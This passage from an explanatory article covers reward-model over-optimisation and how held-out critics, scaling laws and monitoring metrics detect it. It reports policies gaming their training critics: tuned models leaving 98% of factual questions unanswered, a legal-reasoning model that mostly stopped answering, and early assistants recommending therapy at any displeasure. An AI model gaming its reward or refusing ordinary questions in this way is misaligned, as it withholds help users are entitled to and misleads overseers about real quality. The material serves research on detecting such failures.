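The proxy gave its highest score to the right answer when there were ten to choose from, but to a nonsensical one when there were a hundred. The later recovery in the gold score shows how erratic the results for a single prompt are, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

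### The formulas and their turning points

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold score, $R$. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and both set the starting policy's score to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much early optimisation improves quality, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Their values depend on the proxy and on the method.

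The Goodhart turn comes where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the turn is at

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad\text{where}\quad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$, and therefore

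$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad\text{where}\quad R=\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

As an illustration, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n. The turn is then at $d=2.5$, which is 6.25 nats. Solving $\ln n-(n-1)/n=6.25$ gives an n of about 1,400. The gold score around that point is:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
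| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is very flat. Searching 60,000 answers instead of 1,400 lowers the gold score by 0.09, and the result is still almost as good as best-of-100. Under the formula with these coefficients, quality would return to its starting level only when best-of-n searched about 200 billion answers. Developers with a noisy measure of quality could easily miss such a small decline, though they would lose little quality as a result.

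Reinforcement learning can go much further. With the same coefficients, quality would peak at nearly 3,000 nats, which shows only that coefficients for one method can't be used for the other. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, again for illustration, quality peaks at about 20 nats and falls back to its starting level by about 148. A policy can move that far in practice, as the summariser that reached 250 nats did.

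Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had searched at most 1,000 answers. They then searched 60,000, and the formula accurately predicted the gold scores. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen, although searching 60 times as many answers increased $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2.

Gao and colleagues never tested the reinforcement-learning formula this way. They did check that a curve fitted to small divergences extends to larger ones, but they had chosen its form after seeing data from the whole range. The formula also cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse.

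They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, which rises roughly in proportion to $d$ but not closely enough to fit a straight line. The laws therefore predict quality but not how much the proxy's score overstates it. Fitting the laws also requires gold scores from early in a run, which developers don't have outside a synthetic experiment.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to noise. Since normally distributed noise cannot make quality fall, they expect the $\beta$ term to come mostly from the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. The experiments are consistent with this interpretation but do not test it, because the causes of the two coefficients cannot be identified from the fitted curve alone.

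### What moves the turn

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies did better, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew for both methods. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy size and let $\beta$ account for all the differences. Because $\beta$ is inside an exponential in that formula, small reductions in it have a large effect. In the illustration above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the turn from 20 nats to 41 and raises the peak from 1.8 to 2.2.

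With a crude critic, quality can start to fall after much less optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples, to optimise ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality, as judged by the labellers, peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Gao and colleagues checked whether the proxies just needed more training steps. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the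 proxies needed new comparisons rather than repetition. The researchers also found that larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold, but they were less sure of this result because it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. The evidence for this was weak. If it holds, a test on held-out comparisons would help developers choose between critics, but they would still not know how far they could optimise against the chosen critic before real quality began to fall.

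The size of the policy had little effect on how quickly it exploited the proxy. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence from the initial policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

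The widely used KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but developers would have got the same quality by running without a penalty and stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may depend heavily on their training settings. If they are general, choosing a penalty is no easier than choosing when to stop, since too weak a penalty lets the policy continue after the gold score starts to fall.

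Another option is to replace the critic as the policy moves. Suppose developers divide a run of total length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If every stage follows the reinforcement-learning formula with the same coefficients, each earns $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\ln(d/k))$, and together they earn

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

With $k$ stages, the new proxies add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score. With $\beta=0.4$ and $d=4.5$, four stages instead of one would add about 2.5, more than the gain at the single-stage peak. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it experimentally. They note that it must fail for large $k$, since the underlying law breaks down over very short distances.

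### Tuning without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. In the best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began. Training adjusts the policy until differences in this score fit the recorded preferences, so the policy is in effect its own critic. A smaller constant lets the policy move further from its starting point.

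Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality turns down even when there is no separate critic to exploit. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 of the Reddit comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the constant. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat the dataset's own on 256 unseen posts.

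For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence grew. The least constrained runs usually peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in any one run could be noise, but the same rise and fall appeared across methods and model sizes.

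Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula. The win rates therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

The cause must be somewhat different here, because no reward model scores new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with opposite results. If the starting policy gave those two answers equal probability, DPO's objective requires only that they stay equal. A policy that gives them 50% each meets this requirement, but so does one that gives them 1% each and puts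 the other 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Among models of the same size, a policy's win rate had no clear relation to its training loss or to how accurately its implicit scores predicted preferences. The decline became visible only because GPT-4, which had no part in the training, judged the summaries.

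### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

The argument assumes an idealised world in which the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and developers learn about responses only from comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and developers have no reason to expect any other response to be better than average. They therefore cannot do better than pick the best of $2M$ draws, which lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ above the mean. The divergence budget sets a separate limit, since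 a policy that has moved $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound when $M$ and $K$ are large.

If this law is right, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats. Developers can't calculate the budget itself from the law, because the full version multiplies $M$ by the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and nobody knows that share for real data.

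Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on anywhere from 600 comparisons to the full set. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any n.

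For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. Across all three proxy sizes, the line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained between 97% and 99%. This fell to about 95 or 96% when random noise reversed a third of the labels, a test run only on the two smaller proxies.

The evidence that quality grows slowly with data is therefore strong, but the evidence for a square root is weaker. A line in $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. The square root predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The fit was also good from 600 comparisons upwards, so there was probably no threshold at 2,000 like the one Gao and colleagues found, which may have been peculiar to their models.

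This work does not show whether quality falls or levels off after the peak. The fit uses only the best gold score for each proxy, so it leaves out scores at larger n. Aouad and colleagues plot complete curves for four dataset sizes but do not report whether those curves fall.

Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that quality will level off. In their proof that the bound is attainable, the proxy scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average about whatever the policy selects, so a larger divergence budget can never lower expected quality. Expected quality can fall only if the proxy has worse errors than that, as trained reward models evidently do. The law is best read as an upper limit on what the data can support, and Gao and colleagues' formulas remain the better description of what happens when developers optimise too far. Aouad and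 colleagues also trained no policies; they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### The gold model is not a second critic

In both synthetic experiments, the gold model provided the labels and also defined quality, so the results cannot reveal its mistakes. In the riddle about the object full of holes, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, although the sponge is the right answer. A policy that learned to prefer potholes would have improved by the experiment's measure.

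Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. If these models share mistakes that people would notice, the experiments may understate how far quality falls by human standards.

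In Rafailov and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was closer to a held-out critic, because people had supplied the preferences and GPT-4 only judged the results. Other researchers have instead trained a second scorer on a separate part of the data.

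## What a held-out critic's score reveals, and how to read it

If a held-out critic's errors are unrelated to the training critic's, its average score is an unbiased estimate of how good the optimised outputs are. If the two critics share errors, the gap between their scores is usually smaller than the inflation in the training critic's score. The normal model from the 100-letters example gives the size of this difference.

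### How much of the inflation the gap shows

Suppose that both critics score a letter of quality $U$ with some error:

$$A=U+Z_A,\qquad B=U+Z_B$$

The developers keep the letters that A scores highest, then look at B's scores for those letters. Among letters that A scored $a$, B's expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid A=a]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid A=a]+\mathbb{E}[Z_B\mid A=a]$$

If $Z_B$ averages zero and is independent of both $U$ and $Z_A$, then A's score carries no information about B's error, so the last term is zero and B's expected score equals the expected quality of the selected letters. This holds even if the distributions aren't normal. The developers don't need to know how large either critic's errors are, although they would need to know this to correct A's scores by Bayes' rule. They do need to average B's scores over many letters, because B's score for any single letter still contains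 an error.

Now suppose that the two errors are jointly normal and independent of quality, with equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$. For a given value of $Z_A$, the expected value of $Z_B$ is then $\rho Z_A$. B therefore repeats a share $\rho$ of A's average error on the selected letters, and subtracting B's score from A's leaves the rest:

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}[Z_A-Z_B\mid A=a]=(1-\rho)\times\text{inflation}$$

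For the best of 100 letters, with all variances equal to 1, this gives:

| Error correlation ρ | A's score | True quality | B's score | Inflation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 |

The developers see only the two scores, so they can't tell what $\rho$ is. If the scores are 3.55 and 2.66, the letter's quality could be 1.77, with the critics sharing half their error, or it could be 2.66, with independent errors and a more accurate critic A. To estimate $\rho$, developers need outputs whose quality they know. Gao and colleagues already suspected that reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

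With equal variances and $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the gap is a lower bound on the inflation. If B's errors instead have a standard deviation $k$ times as large as A's, the gap is $(1-k\rho)$ times the inflation. With $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, for example, the gap would be zero.

The derivation also assumes that B's errors would average zero on the selected letters if A's errors were not involved. B's good record on ordinary letters doesn't guarantee this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language-model judges on a fixed validation set and then used them as live training signals. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed set at every size studied, but often did worse as training signals. The study concerns training critics, so it bears on held-out critics only by analogy, but B also has to score text unlike the text developers checked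 it on.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), built the same separation between choosing and valuing into a learning algorithm. In ordinary Q-learning, a system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. When an action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the system moves its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

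where $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Taking the largest of several noisy estimates brings in the optimizer's curse, here called **maximisation bias**, and each overestimate also feeds into later estimates.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and learns them from separate experience. To update $Q_A$, the system uses $Q_A$ to pick the best-looking next action $a^*$ but takes that action's value from $Q_B$:

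$$r+\gamma\,Q_B(s',a^*)$$

On other steps the two sets swap roles. $Q_B$ has no reason to overvalue $a^*$, because its errors did not influence the choice.

Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette, where a player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or stop playing, which earned nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 with the less suitable learning rate, and at about $9.60 with a better one. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and did not significantly underestimate them.

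In other settings, however, the held-out critic's score can underestimate the value of the best action. If $Q_B$ is unbiased, its expected value for $a^*$, the action $Q_A$ picks, equals the true value of $a^*$, which cannot exceed the value of the best action. The score is therefore too low on average whenever there is some chance that $Q_A$ picks an inferior action.

This matters for a held-out critic only if developers read its score as the quality of the best letter available, rather than of the letter chosen. If the critics' errors are independent, B's 1.77 is the correct expected quality of the letter that A chose. The best of the 100 letters has an expected quality of 2.51, so 1.77 would underestimate what a perfect critic could have found. In a later analysis, *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) treats selecting on one sample and valuing on another as cross-validation.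 He notes that no estimator of the maximum is unbiased in general, even with only two normal distributions. If all the options are equally good, the cross-validated estimate is unbiased, while the bias from taking the highest score can be at its largest.

Double Q-learning also uses its second estimator for training, so underestimation can affect what the system learns. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, show that it can create several stable but non-optimal solutions. A held-out critic has no such effect because nothing learns from its scores. (Clipped double Q-learning, a later variant, trains on the lower of two estimates.)

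The independence of the second estimator matters here too. Double DQN, a version for neural networks, uses a delayed copy of the first network as its second estimator. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this removes only part of the overestimation, as expected if the copy shares many of the original's errors. Its method trains two separate value functions instead.

### Reading the two curves

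If $\rho$ is below 1 and has not changed, a widening gap shows that inflation has grown. Since inflation can grow while quality rises, developers need B's own score to detect a turn. Suppose that B's average error stays at $\rho$ times A's throughout the run. Between any two checkpoints, the change in quality is then

$$\Delta U=\Delta B-\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\Delta\text{gap}$$

In the writing assistant's second thousand steps, A's average score rose by 1.1 and B's fell by 0.4, so the gap widened by 1.5. Quality fell by 0.4 if the critics' errors are independent, and by 1.9 if $\rho$ is 0.5. When the critics share errors, quality therefore falls by more than B's score does, and a fall in B's score while A's rises is still evidence of a Goodhart turn.

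A rise in B's score is weaker evidence that quality has improved. Suppose A's score rises by 1.0 and B's by 0.2. If the critics' errors are independent, quality rose by 0.2, but if $\rho=0.5$, it fell by 0.6. Under this model, quality falls whenever B gains less than $\rho$ points for each point that A gains. Developers who see B's score rising much more slowly than A's may therefore already have passed the point where quality starts to fall.

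#### Both scores rise

If both critics' scores rise, the simplest explanation is that the outputs are improving. A moderate gap between the scores may only reflect the inflation that selection normally causes. The main alternative is that both critics reward the same mistake, and testing the same critic on new prompts cannot rule this out. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), which has only that kind of test, does not treat its judge's reliability as settled.

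#### A's score rises and B's levels off

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this pattern in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to tune small Qwen and Llama models against reward models from both families, and scored answers to the same 500 prompts every ten steps. They used the average score from two larger reward models, the gold score, as a proxy for true quality. In one run, with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600, then stayed level with no significant fall while the training critic's score kept rising. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

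They summarise such runs with a **capture index**, which is 1 minus the gain in gold score divided by the gain in the training critic's score. It is 0 if the whole gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if quality fell over the period. In this run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Because the index measures gains from the start of the run, it responds slowly when quality starts to fall. For the writing assistant, with B's score in place of the gold score, the index is 0.2 after a thousand steps and 0.69 after two thousand, although B's score fell during the second thousand. Over those steps alone, the index is 1.36.

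A level average can also hide large changes in opposite directions, or changes on prompts that the test set hardly covers. Wang and colleagues gave the tuned models 300 simple factual questions, which tested something their ordinary prompts did not. Llama policies tuned on a Llama reward model left 98% of them unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. They answered 2% correctly, down from 35% before tuning. Yet in every main run, the gold score on the ordinary prompts had dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Developers should therefore break B's scores down by type of prompt before they call a plateau harmless.

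B's scores may also level off because most letters already get nine or ten out of ten, which leaves the average little room to rise. Comparing pairs of letters could still show further improvement.

#### A's score rises and B's falls

This is the pattern that a Goodhart turn produces, but B might have a prejudice of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, who studied how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, points out that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same both times. A judge that gives every letter half a point too little still measures the change correctly. But a dislike of long letters doesn't cancel if tuning has made the letters longer. (Kaplan's own exception is a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots, where it would not show at all.)

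Wang and colleagues used a technique that can help identify such biases. They removed one feature at a time from the tuned models' answers, such as formatting, disclaimers or concluding summaries, left the other words unchanged, and scored the answers again. In the runs with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap between the training critic's score and the gold score. Developers whose held-out critic has begun to score their letters lower could do the same. If B's score recovers once the bullet points are removed, B was marking the letters down for them, and a person can decide whether bullet points make the letters worse.

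#### Both scores fall

Overoptimisation does not explain this pattern, because optimisation is no longer raising A's score. Training may have become unstable, for instance because updates are too large, or a strong KL penalty may be pulling the policy back towards its starting point. The prompts at that checkpoint may also be harder, or a fault may be cutting off outputs before scoring. If A's score is still rising on the training prompts and falls only on new ones, the likely cause is overfitting.

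### Setting up the comparison

The developers should choose B before the run begins, along with its instructions, the test prompts and the dates of the checkpoints. If they try several critics afterwards and keep the one with the most convincing curve, they have selected for that critic's errors. Stopping the run where B's score is highest is also selection, so B's score at that point will tend to be too high.

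At each checkpoint, both critics score the same outputs. If each critic sees a different sample, some of the gap between their scores will come from the samples. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also helps, so that a change in scores doesn't reflect a change in prompt difficulty.

#### A common scale

The gap is meaningful only when the two scores are in the same units. Wang and colleagues subtracted each critic's average on a reference set of untuned outputs and divided by its standard deviation on that set. This is convenient, but it can create a gap where there is no inflation. Suppose A measures quality perfectly and B adds noise with the same variance as quality. The letter A scores highest out of 100 is then expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above A's average. B's expected score for that letter is the same number of raw points above average, but B's scores are more spread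 out, so this is only 1.77 of B's standard deviations. The standardised gap is therefore about 0.7, even though A's score is not inflated.

If developers know the quality of a few hundred untuned outputs, they can estimate how many points each critic adds per unit of quality and rescale the scores accordingly. Otherwise they should rely more on the direction of B's curve than on the size of the gap, since rescaling can't turn a rise into a fall.

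A **win rate** avoids the problem of units. The critic compares each tuned output with the starting policy's output for the same prompt, and the win rate is how often the tuned output wins. Suppose the win rate under B climbs to 70% and then drops to 62%. By B's judgment, the policy is past its peak but still better than the starting policy. Win rates lose information near 100%, and they don't measure how much better the winner is.

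#### How many prompts

The test should use the difference between two checkpoints on each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference over $n$ prompts as

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the difference on a single prompt. If $d$ has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, so a drop of 0.1 equals two standard errors. Comparing the same prompts matters a good deal. If B's scores at each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, $d$ also has a standard deviation of 1. With different prompts at each checkpoint, developers would need 800 per checkpoint for the same precision.

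An observed drop of two standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level, but developers need a larger margin when choosing how many prompts to test. If the true drop is 0.1, a test with 400 prompts will miss it about half the time. By Miller's sample-size formula, developers need about 785 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 400 prompts, the smallest drop they would have an 80% chance of detecting is 0.14.

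These figures treat the prompts as independent. Ten versions of the same request for a refund letter provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

Developers can detect smaller differences with the same prompts by averaging results over consecutive checkpoints. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs on 500 programming problems. With one attempt per problem at a single checkpoint, a paired comparison put the difference at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. However, averaging also makes it harder to tell when a held-out critic's score started to fall. Wang also warns that when a training curve is drawn on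 fixed questions, its fluctuations between checkpoints come from the model giving different answers, and don't show how different the curve would be with another set of questions.

#### False alarms and missed changes

Looking at many checkpoints produces false alarms. Karwowski and colleagues could measure a turn's size as the fall from the highest true reward to the final one because they used a simulation, where the true reward is known exactly. With real scores, the highest reading is partly luck. Suppose quality is constant and B gives 60 readings, each with an independent error of 0.05. The highest will be about 0.12 above the true level, so a later reading will on average look like a drop of 0.12. Because of this, Wang and colleagues smoothed their curves before measuring the fall. Confirming an apparent drop on fresh prompts is another safeguard.

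Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the developers score two independent samples from the same model. The difference should be zero, and if it isn't, they learn how much apparent change comes from noise. In his experiments, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. He also recommends stating how large a change could have gone undetected. If 400 prompts show a drop of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, "no significant fall" is a weak result, because the 95% interval includes a drop of 0.12.

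*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) used a held-out judge from a different model family than the training judge, with a separate marking guide, to score 1,000 outputs per system. It treats systems as tied if their scores differ by less than 0.03, the half-width of a 95% interval, so 0.702 and 0.688 are a tie. Strictly, that half-width applies to one system's average. For the difference between two independent averages it would be about 0.042, though comparing the systems prompt by prompt could reduce it.

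### Two formulas from a legal-reasoning experiment

Developers can compute a single number from the two curves instead of reading both. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried two formulas for this while training the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The training reward counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The researchers also logged a "true reward" that they did not train on, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

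The training reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near zero. But on 320 test questions, the share answered correctly fell from 50% to about 7%, because the model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share answered incorrectly also fell, from 40% to about 4%, so the average true reward only dropped from +0.10 to about +0.035. Which measure better describes quality depends on whether a user would rather have no answer than an unreliable one.

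Even the collapse has two possible explanations. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the model had to put its answer last. Because the reward favoured length, responses grew to an average of 250 tokens in the second half of training. The model may have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, or it may have reached the limit before it could give one. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

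#### The rolling correlation

Their first formula is the correlation between the training reward $r_p$ and the true reward $r_t$ over the latest $W$ responses:

$$GDM_t=\mathrm{corr}\big(r_p(y_s),\,r_t(y_s)\big),\qquad s=t-W,\dots,t$$

With $W=128$, each window covers about four training steps. The value stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.020. Chance alone would produce values of about 0.09 in either direction, so there is no detectable relation. This is evidence that the reward was not selecting for correct answers, but it does not show when the model's answers got worse.

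The rolling correlation can also give a false alarm, because in the normal model it shrinks with selection even though quality keeps rising. Sahoo and Shenk expect a healthy reward to have a correlation near 1, but in the normal model the correlation is lower than that even before selection.

The correlation between the two critics' scores can also miss the point where quality starts to fall. Suppose the assistant learns to open every letter with a flattering sentence that adds 3 points to A's score and takes 1 point off quality. Once every letter in the window has the sentence, the correlation is the same as before, because adding a constant to either score doesn't change it. Comparing the two critics' average scores would show the problem at once.

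#### The regret gap

The second formula compares the gains in the two rewards since the start of the run, using smoothed averages:

$$RG_t=\big[\bar r_p(t)-\bar r_p(0)\big]-\alpha\big[\bar r_t(t)-\bar r_t(0)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ converts true reward into units of training reward. It is the covariance of the two smoothed rewards over the first 10% of the run, divided by the variance of the true reward. If the two rewards keep moving together as they did in that period, the regret gap stays at zero.

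With $\alpha=1$, the regret gap is simply the growth in inflation, so a positive value does not by itself indicate a turn.

The formula also depends heavily on the warm-up period, during which Sahoo and Shenk assume that the two rewards move together. In their run, the warm-up lasted until about step 48, but accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The final regret gap was 1.097, roughly half the training reward's total rise of about 2.2. The term with $\alpha$ must therefore have removed about 1.1, even though the true reward hardly moved. That small change, perhaps only noise, seems to have had a large effect on the result.

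If quality falls from the first step, $\alpha$ can be negative. Suppose the training reward rises by 2 points for every point of quality lost, so that $\alpha=-2$. Once the training reward has risen by 4 and quality has fallen by 2, the regret gap is $4-(-2)(-2)=0$. It stays at zero as long as reward and quality keep changing in that ratio.

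## Experiments that trained on one learned scorer and checked with another

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested a held-out critic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They took a large set of comparisons in which crowdworkers had chosen between two replies from an AI assistant, split it in half, and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then used reinforcement learning to tune policies against one reward model, and scored the same policies with the other, which played no part in their training.

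The experiment covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, giving 49 evaluations per set.

In every case the two scores agreed closely at first, but later the held-out model's score was lower. With the largest reward models, they agreed until about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues interpret the separation as a sign that policies can exploit a reward model more easily at higher scores.

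They report that the held-out score lagged behind the training score, but not that it fell. The experiment is therefore evidence that the training score was inflated, but not of a Goodhart turn. Quality may still have fallen undetected if the two critics share errors. The plateau in Wang and colleagues' 2026 runs was a similar result with newer models.

The two scores were reasonably comparable. Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand other samples, which gave the two a common zero, and a difference of 1 stands for the same predicted odds in both. The runs were also narrow in that they limited responses to 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, so a policy had little scope to exploit any tendency of the reward model to score long answers higher.

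### Larger reward models and human ratings

Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust, partly because the larger held-out models gave strong and weak policies scores that were further apart. That ability to distinguish policies is useful in a held-out critic, but it doesn't show that the larger models would resist optimisation.

The comparison between the two sets of runs is more direct. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model, and worse than policies of the same size trained against a large reward model. The size of the effect is uncertain because some runs with small models became unstable and had to stop early. The direction matches Gao and colleagues' later finding that larger proxies are more robust to optimisation.

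Crowdworkers also rated snapshots of the final assistant, whose reward model was trained on all the available comparisons. They did not rate the policies from the split-data runs. In each conversation, two snapshots replied at every turn, and the crowdworker chose the better reply. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings. A one-point difference in reward-model score should correspond to about 174 Elo points.

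The ratings rose substantially during tuning, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Bai and colleagues give three possible reasons:

- **Different conversations.** The prediction came from single replies to conversations that other models had written. The crowdworkers talked to the tuned snapshots from start to finish.
- **Adding up differences.** Suppose snapshot 3 scores 2 points above snapshot 2, which scores 2 points above snapshot 1. The reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring snapshot 88% of the time in each of those pairs, and 98% of the time between snapshots 3 and 1. The first two predictions could be right and the third too high.
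- **Errors in the reward model.** It may have overrated the kind of reply that tuning produced.

To separate these, they had the reward model score the crowdworkers' own conversations. Its predictions then came much closer to the ratings, so the change of conversations explains a significant part of the discrepancy. A developer who compared only the original prediction with the ratings would have attributed too much of the discrepancy to the reward model. Counting which reply the reward model preferred, instead of averaging its scores, made little difference.

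The human ratings can't show how far the held-out reward models were also wrong, because the ratings concern different policies. Bai and colleagues call the split-data experiment inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way.

Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They trace this partly to their instructions for the harmlessness data, which had crowdworkers choose the more harmful reply and so gave the reward model no examples of sophisticated good replies. A random split of those data would have left the same omission in both halves.

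### Control scores for generated molecules

Chemists had already used the split-data design on programs that invent molecules. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, wanted to know whether these programs find promising drug candidates or exploit the model that scores their molecules. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the original experiment in detail and dispute its conclusion.

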